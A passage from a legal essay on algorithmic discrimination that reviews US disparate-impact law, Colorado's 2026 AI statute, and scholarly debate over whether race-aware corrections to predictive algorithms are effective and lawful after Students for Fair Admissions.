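Outsiders seldom have this access. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without an algorithm's training data, target and method, researchers "can only guess" at the cause of a disparity. Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements did not establish the cause of the disparity it found. Chien and colleagues examined 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and list information barriers and missing data on protected traits among the main obstacles.

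Access to a company's records can also help clear it of discrimination. In 2019, customers complained that the lender behind the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. Comparing spouses' credit limits could not settle whether the lender had discriminated unlawfully. New York's financial regulator examined the lender's records, including data on nearly 400,000 applicants, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

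Pasquale has since gone beyond asking for disclosure, though he did not frame this later work as a reply to Chander. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), he contrasted efforts to improve existing systems with the question of whether anyone should use them at all. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Gianclaudio Malgieri proposed that companies obtain a licence before deploying a high-risk system, which would require them to demonstrate that it is accurate and does not discriminate. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the design information, whereas an outcome audit can leave an outsider to explain a gap from the results alone.

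### Disparate-impact liability in December 2026

Disparate-impact law is the main basis for a legal claim over an unequal outcome, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties may not sue to enforce such regulations.

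Workers and tenants can still sue, because a president cannot repeal the provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still stands. Chien and colleagues list a settlement by SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, over claims that its scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Private claimants lack an agency's investigative powers, so the information barriers are more serious for them.

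States and cities have made their own rules. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Illinois has passed a law against AI-related discrimination in employment. Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further and would have required developers and users of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. But on 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

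The replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers some rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies will have to give consumers satisfactory explanations of AI-assisted decisions and cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Colorado has thus moved from a duty concerned with discriminatory results towards the explanations that Pasquale wanted.

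Colorado's law should take effect on 1 January 2027, although a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already suspended. The state's attorney general has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a July federal proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though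 the state had repealed it.

The health algorithm illustrates the case for disparate-impact liability. It did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues traced its bias to the choice of target without finding any intent to harm Black patients. A law limited to intentional discrimination would probably not cover it. Liability for unjustified results gives an organisation a reason to look for a better target, and predictive multiplicity suggests that it will often find an alternative that is nearly as accurate.

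Trump's order describes such liability as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different results, and argues that it pushes employers towards racial balancing. The first complaint overstates the law, because employers can defend a practice as job-related and plaintiffs in housing cases must show that a policy caused the disparity. The second is harder to dismiss, because an employer that cannot easily justify its software may prefer to adjust the results by race, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' examinations. Audits also risk error, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that how an auditor designs a test can matter as much as the demographic effects it measures. The records that Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep would reduce both risks, because an employer could use them to show a court what produced the gap.

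## Whether algorithmic affirmative action works and is lawful

Chander proposed algorithmic affirmative action without working out in detail whether the law allows it. Later scholars who took up that question cite his essay for different purposes. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, cites it in footnote 8 to support the premise that algorithms can replicate real-world inequality, and in footnote 19 as the call for the remedy that Bent's article defends. Bent also retells Chander's college admissions example and thanks him for comments.

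Other citations fit the essay less well. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), lists Chander among those who call for algorithmic affirmative action. But she also cites him as an example of those who demand excluding race and its close correlates from an algorithm's inputs, even though he wants designers to pay attention to race. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), includes him among writers who point out that algorithms lack transparency, although Chander expected little from publishing their design.

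Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects to the label "algorithmic affirmative action." She names Chander and Mayson as scholars who apply it to any attention to race in model-building without discussing whether that is lawful. This is largely fair to Chander, who mentions several Supreme Court cases but does not test each of his proposals against them. He applies the label to measures as different as deleting home addresses and selecting people in proportion to the population. Much of the later disagreement comes from scholars having different measures in mind.

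### Mayson's case against equal predictions

Mayson writes about software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime. For her, algorithmic affirmative action means adjusting the software until its predictions, or its errors, are equal across racial groups. She argues this misidentifies the problem, because every prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, a competent algorithm will predict more arrests of Black people, and so will a judge relying on experience.

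Mayson's objection depends on why the arrest rates differ. If police have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, arrests exaggerate the difference in offending. A designer could correct the exaggeration if its size were known, but it rarely is, because nobody observes crime directly. Mayson would rather stop predicting arrests for minor offences. She argues that if offending rates do differ, equalising the predictions treats people who pose the same risk differently and may add errors that fall mainly on Black communities.

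An appendix illustrates the last point with rearrest rates for violent crime, taken from juvenile records that the criminologist Richard Berk analysed. Mayson supposes that, in both groups, an algorithm wrongly flags 10% of the juveniles whom police will not rearrest and misses 80% of those whom they will.

| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 140 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 860 | 960 |
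| Wrongly flagged (10% of those not rearrested) | 86 | 96 |
| Missed (80% of those rearrested) | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |
| Correctly flagged | 28 | 8 |

Equal error rates therefore produce 70 more errors per 1,000 Black juveniles. Mayson assumes that violent crime stays within racial groups, so she counts a missed rearrest as a harm to the juvenile's own community. She counts a correct flag as a crime averted. Subtracting averted crimes from errors leaves a net harm of 170 for the Black group and 120 for the white group.

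That total counts a wrongly flagged child the same as a missed rearrest. Many people would give the wrongful flag more weight if it led to detention. If one wrongful flag counted for more than six missed rearrests, the white group would have the greater net harm.

Mayson also varies the example so that the algorithm misses only 10% of rearrests but wrongly flags 40% of the juveniles who are not rearrested. The net cost per 1,000 is then lower for Black juveniles, at 232 compared with 352. But if the system handles twice as many Black juveniles, the total for their community is still higher, at 464 compared with 352. The algorithm would also flag nearly half of all juveniles, which makes it almost useless.

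Both versions show that equal error rates can leave unequal burdens. They do not show that equalising the rates made the burdens worse, because neither includes the algorithm before anyone equalised them, and Mayson claims only that equalising might have that effect.

Mayson reports Berk's actual results in her footnotes. When Berk trained an algorithm for accuracy alone, it predicted rearrest for 33% of Black juveniles and 17% of white juveniles. He then required the same ratio of wrongful flags to missed rearrests in each group, and the figures fell to 29% and 10%. The gap grew from 16 points to 19, as Mayson says. Yet the algorithm flagged fewer Black juveniles than before, and among Black juveniles whom police did not rearrest, the share wrongly flagged fell from 28% to 22%. Whether the change looks like an improvement therefore depends on whether the aim is to narrow the gap or to spare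 Black juveniles wrongful flags.

Mayson does not oppose race-aware models in general. She recalls that when she was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men for trivial things, so three past arrests were weak evidence of risk for a Black man but much stronger evidence for a white man. A model that includes race can account for this difference, while a race-blind model will overstate the Black man's risk. She also cites Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who found in national data that including race in a college admissions model improved the predicted grades of admitted students and could increase the number of Black students admitted.

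She also accepts that algorithms for loans, housing or education may serve goals other than describing risk accurately. Her argument is therefore much weaker against Chander's imagined college, which has no obvious reason to reproduce employers' preference for white graduates.

### Title VII and the ban on race-norming

Bent defends the remedy in employment by treating it as voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that gave Black workers at least half the places in a training programme until their share of a plant's skilled craftworkers approached their share of the local labour force. Bent draws the conditions for a valid plan from *Weber* and from *Johnson*, which Chander cites. The plan must respond to a "manifest imbalance" in traditionally segregated jobs and must not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests. If it reserves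 a specific number of positions, it must also be temporary.

The first condition is a problem for an employer whose workforce is already balanced but whose new software would unbalance it. Bent proposes that courts let such an employer act if the uncorrected algorithm would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate-impact case. In support, he cites Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regulations that referred to "potential" adverse impact from "contemplated practices". He also argues that *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, restricts employers mainly after they have given a test. But he presents his proposal as a change or clarification that courts should make, so an employer could not safely assume that courts already accept it.

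A separate provision of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, is harder to avoid. It bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" because of race or sex, even under an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. The provision banned a practice that opponents called race-norming. In the 1980s the Department of Labor used an aptitude test to refer applicants for jobs, and it ranked them only against members of their own racial group, so a raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd.

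Bent argues that the ban does not cover machine-learning models that use existing information about applicants. Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in the same law, and the debates of 1991 were about ability tests. On his reading, an employer with a valid plan could interview white applicants with grade averages of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with grade averages of at least 2.75, because a grade average is not an employment test.

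The textual argument is reasonable for software that reads résumés. It would not help an employer whose software scores applicants' answers to set questions, because that looks much more like a test. Kim agrees that the ban may not cover models built on historical data, but she still expects courts to object to race-based cutoffs as a form of quota.

### Ho and Xiang's constitutional route and Kim's reply

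Public employers and state universities must also satisfy the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. When government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Bent thought that some race-aware models could pass, partly because race would be one factor among many, as it was in the law school admissions system that the Supreme Court upheld in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Ho and Xiang reject this comparison in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). On the same day as *Grutter*, the Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate system, which gave underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. That system also considered grades, test scores, essays and much else. The Court objected to the fixed numerical weight, and an algorithm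 has to turn any preference into numbers.

Ho and Xiang look instead to cases about government contracts. Courts have let public bodies favour minority-owned firms by explicit amounts, for instance by adjusting bid prices, if there is strong evidence that the public body contributed to discrimination and the preference is narrowly tailored to remedy it. A university might measure how far its preference for the children of alumni had disadvantaged minority applicants. If the disadvantage was 20 points, a 20-point correction would have a basis that Michigan's lacked. This approach also determines how large a correction should be, which most technical methods leave to the designer's discretion.

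Ho and Xiang's approach does little for the problem that most concerned Chander, viral discrimination, in which the bias usually comes from someone else. The college in his example inherits bias from employers and would struggle to prove that it was itself responsible. Ho and Xiang concede that their approach may therefore protect minorities too little. They note that the Supreme Court has let governments act when they were a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market, but a college would have to interpret that idea very broadly to rely on it.

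Kim also objects that, in practice, few public bodies will volunteer evidence of their own discrimination, since it could expose them to lawsuits. Her main reply to Bent, and to Ho and Xiang, is that they should ask whether a particular model discriminates against anyone before asking how to justify race-aware models.

Employers already do many things with race in mind that courts do not treat as discrimination. In *Rogers v. Haley* (2006), a white correctional officer complained that his employer had attracted more Black competitors by advertising vacancies widely. A federal court in Alabama rejected the claim because nobody had excluded white applicants or denied him promotion over his race. Kim argues that many corrections to algorithms are similar because they change an applicant's odds without deciding the result by race.

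The label matters to her because "affirmative action" suggests a preference, and a preference suggests a departure from a fair starting point. There may be no such starting point, since several models can be equally accurate. If no single model is correct, a rejected white applicant cannot easily show that he would have succeeded under the "correct" one. The argument is strongest when designers are choosing among new models. It is weaker when a company changes a working model after seeing the racial results, because the old model then provides a comparison.

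### Rejecting an algorithm and replacing it

Nachbar divides such a change into two decisions, rejecting the old algorithm and adopting a new one. The rejection affects everyone subject to the old algorithm, and applicants rarely have a right to any particular method of selection. The New Haven firefighters were unusual because they had spent months studying for an examination tied to their union contract. Nachbar therefore expects courts to be lenient about the rejection, even when a racial gap prompted it.

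He is stricter about the replacement. If an employer adopts a new algorithm to produce a particular racial balance, he considers that disparate treatment, even if the algorithm never uses race. An employer may hope for more balanced results but should choose the replacement for how well it serves the business. He criticises Kim for saying that employers may "change" their procedures, since the word covers both decisions.

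On Nachbar's reasoning, the owner of the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could switch its target from medical cost to illness because illness is a better measure of who needs care, but not in order to raise the Black share of the highest-risk group. Kim would allow the switch even if racial inequality motivated it, because it does not sort individual patients by race.

Nachbar's rule is hard to follow. Under disparate-impact law, an employer can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and it cannot find one without comparing the racial results of different models. That comparison would also be evidence of the intent that Nachbar warns about. *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) gives Kim some support. A white police captain missed a promotion after the city adopted a new examination, and a federal appeals court ruled against him,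 even assuming the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results.

### Baker's warning about quotas

Stewart Baker, a lawyer, thinks that algorithmic affirmative action leads to quotas. *Stealth Quotas*, his October 2022 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, criticises a White House blueprint for AI rights and a federal privacy bill that Congress never passed. In his reading, both treated a disparity itself as the harm, so the only cure was to remove it. He adds that engineers cannot separate the legitimate from the illegitimate reasons for a model's predictions, so they can only train it on an imaginary fair world or penalise it for unequal results.

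Baker imagines an Ivy League college that trains a model on past students' grades and then forces it to admit a different racial mix. The model would still pick the strongest applicants within each group, but some individuals would lose their places because of their race. The developer would make the adjustment before selling the software, so the rejected applicants, and perhaps even the college, would not know how large it was.

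His claim that only quotas can remove a disparity is too strong, since changing the health algorithm's target greatly reduced one without any racial quota. But his objection applies to the proportional selection that Chander cites in his footnote, and his point about secrecy is good. It resembles Pasquale's complaint, though the hidden preference runs in the other direction. A company that kept records of its training data and adjustments would at least give a rejected applicant something to examine.

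### *Students for Fair Admissions*

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the Court found that the programmes lacked "sufficiently focused and measurable objectives", used race negatively, involved stereotyping, and had no meaningful end point. A university may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life. For example, it could credit an applicant's courage in overcoming discrimination, as long as it rewards the courage and not the applicant's race.

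The decision badly weakens Bent's constitutional argument, which relied on *Grutter*'s acceptance of diversity as a compelling interest. Ho and Xiang's approach remains available in principle, because the Court still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Kim had predicted in 2022 that the ruling would probably be specific to higher education, and the Court did confine itself to admissions. It did not decide how Title VII applies to employers' software, or whether considering racial effects when choosing data or a target counts as classifying people by race if the finished model never uses anyone's race.

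In a passage that could apply well beyond admissions, the Court repeated an old rule that what a government cannot do directly it "cannot" do "indirectly". That rule casts doubt on another of Bent's suggestions, "algorithmic affirmative action by proxy". A public employer would hide race from the model but adjust the model so that changing an applicant's neighbourhood from a poor, mostly minority one to a wealthy, mostly white one would barely change the prediction. Bent thought this safer than using race.

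According to Fagan, an institution may still use neutral factors that correlate with race, such as low income, but may not use them as a disguise for race. The difference is intent, which is hard to prove. He notes that using neutral criteria to pursue diversity has also come into question, citing *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. The appeals court in that case, however, upheld a selective public school's admissions policy.

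Fagan proposes a test that relies less on motive. If two models are equally accurate, the institution should use the one whose variables' predictive power depends less on their link to a protected trait. In his example, a bank finds that changes of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, which shows that they were only proxies for divorce. The bank should replace them with an unrelated variable if it can do so without losing accuracy. If accuracy would fall slightly, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could set a cap on proxies.

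Chander's example of a college shows the limits of this test. Postcodes help the college predict who will find a job, so Fagan's basic rule would let it keep using them unless another variable predicted equally well. Fagan mostly takes an institution's goal as given, but the college's problem starts with its decision to predict whom employers will hire.

### Repairing data, changing the target and using different cutoffs

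Legal risk increases the more directly race determines what happens to an individual. Repairing faulty data carries the least risk. Kim gives the example of an employer that discovers its supervisors have rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. Removing those ratings from the training data takes race into account, but white employees have no right to benefit from a biased score. Nachbar agrees that nobody has a legitimate interest in preserving the effects of past discrimination. Ho and Xiang point out that in *Ricci* itself, the Court did not object to the test's designers deliberately oversampling minority firefighters when they studied the job.

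This measure works only when the data are wrong or unrepresentative, but the college's records may describe employers' decisions perfectly. If the college rewrote those records until both groups appeared equally successful, it would be closer to the imaginary world that Baker describes. Kim also warns that a model becomes more legally vulnerable the more it seems designed for proportional results.

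Changing what the algorithm predicts is also fairly safe legally, if the institution can explain why the new target is better. The college could predict graduation instead of employment and explain that its purpose is to educate students. Kim considers such a choice clearly lawful. But Nachbar's argument and the Court's language about indirect means are reasons for more caution if the college's records show that it cared only about the racial result.

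The law is less settled when a model uses race to interpret other information, as in Mayson's example of arrests in New Orleans. Kim thinks this should often be lawful, because it can make predictions more accurate without consistently favouring one group. Ho and Xiang are doubtful, since courts have rejected accurate generalisations. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men even though police had arrested 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women for drunk driving.

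Different cutoffs by race carry the greatest legal risk. The 1991 law bans them for employment tests, and Ho and Xiang conclude that they would also violate the federal ban on discrimination in lending. The college could equalise its results at once by admitting the best 50 applicants from each group, but after *Students for Fair Admissions* neither a public college nor a private one that takes federal money could defend this as a way to achieve diversity. It could still recruit in postcode B, drop its algorithm or choose a better target, but none of these would guarantee Black applicants an equal share of the places.
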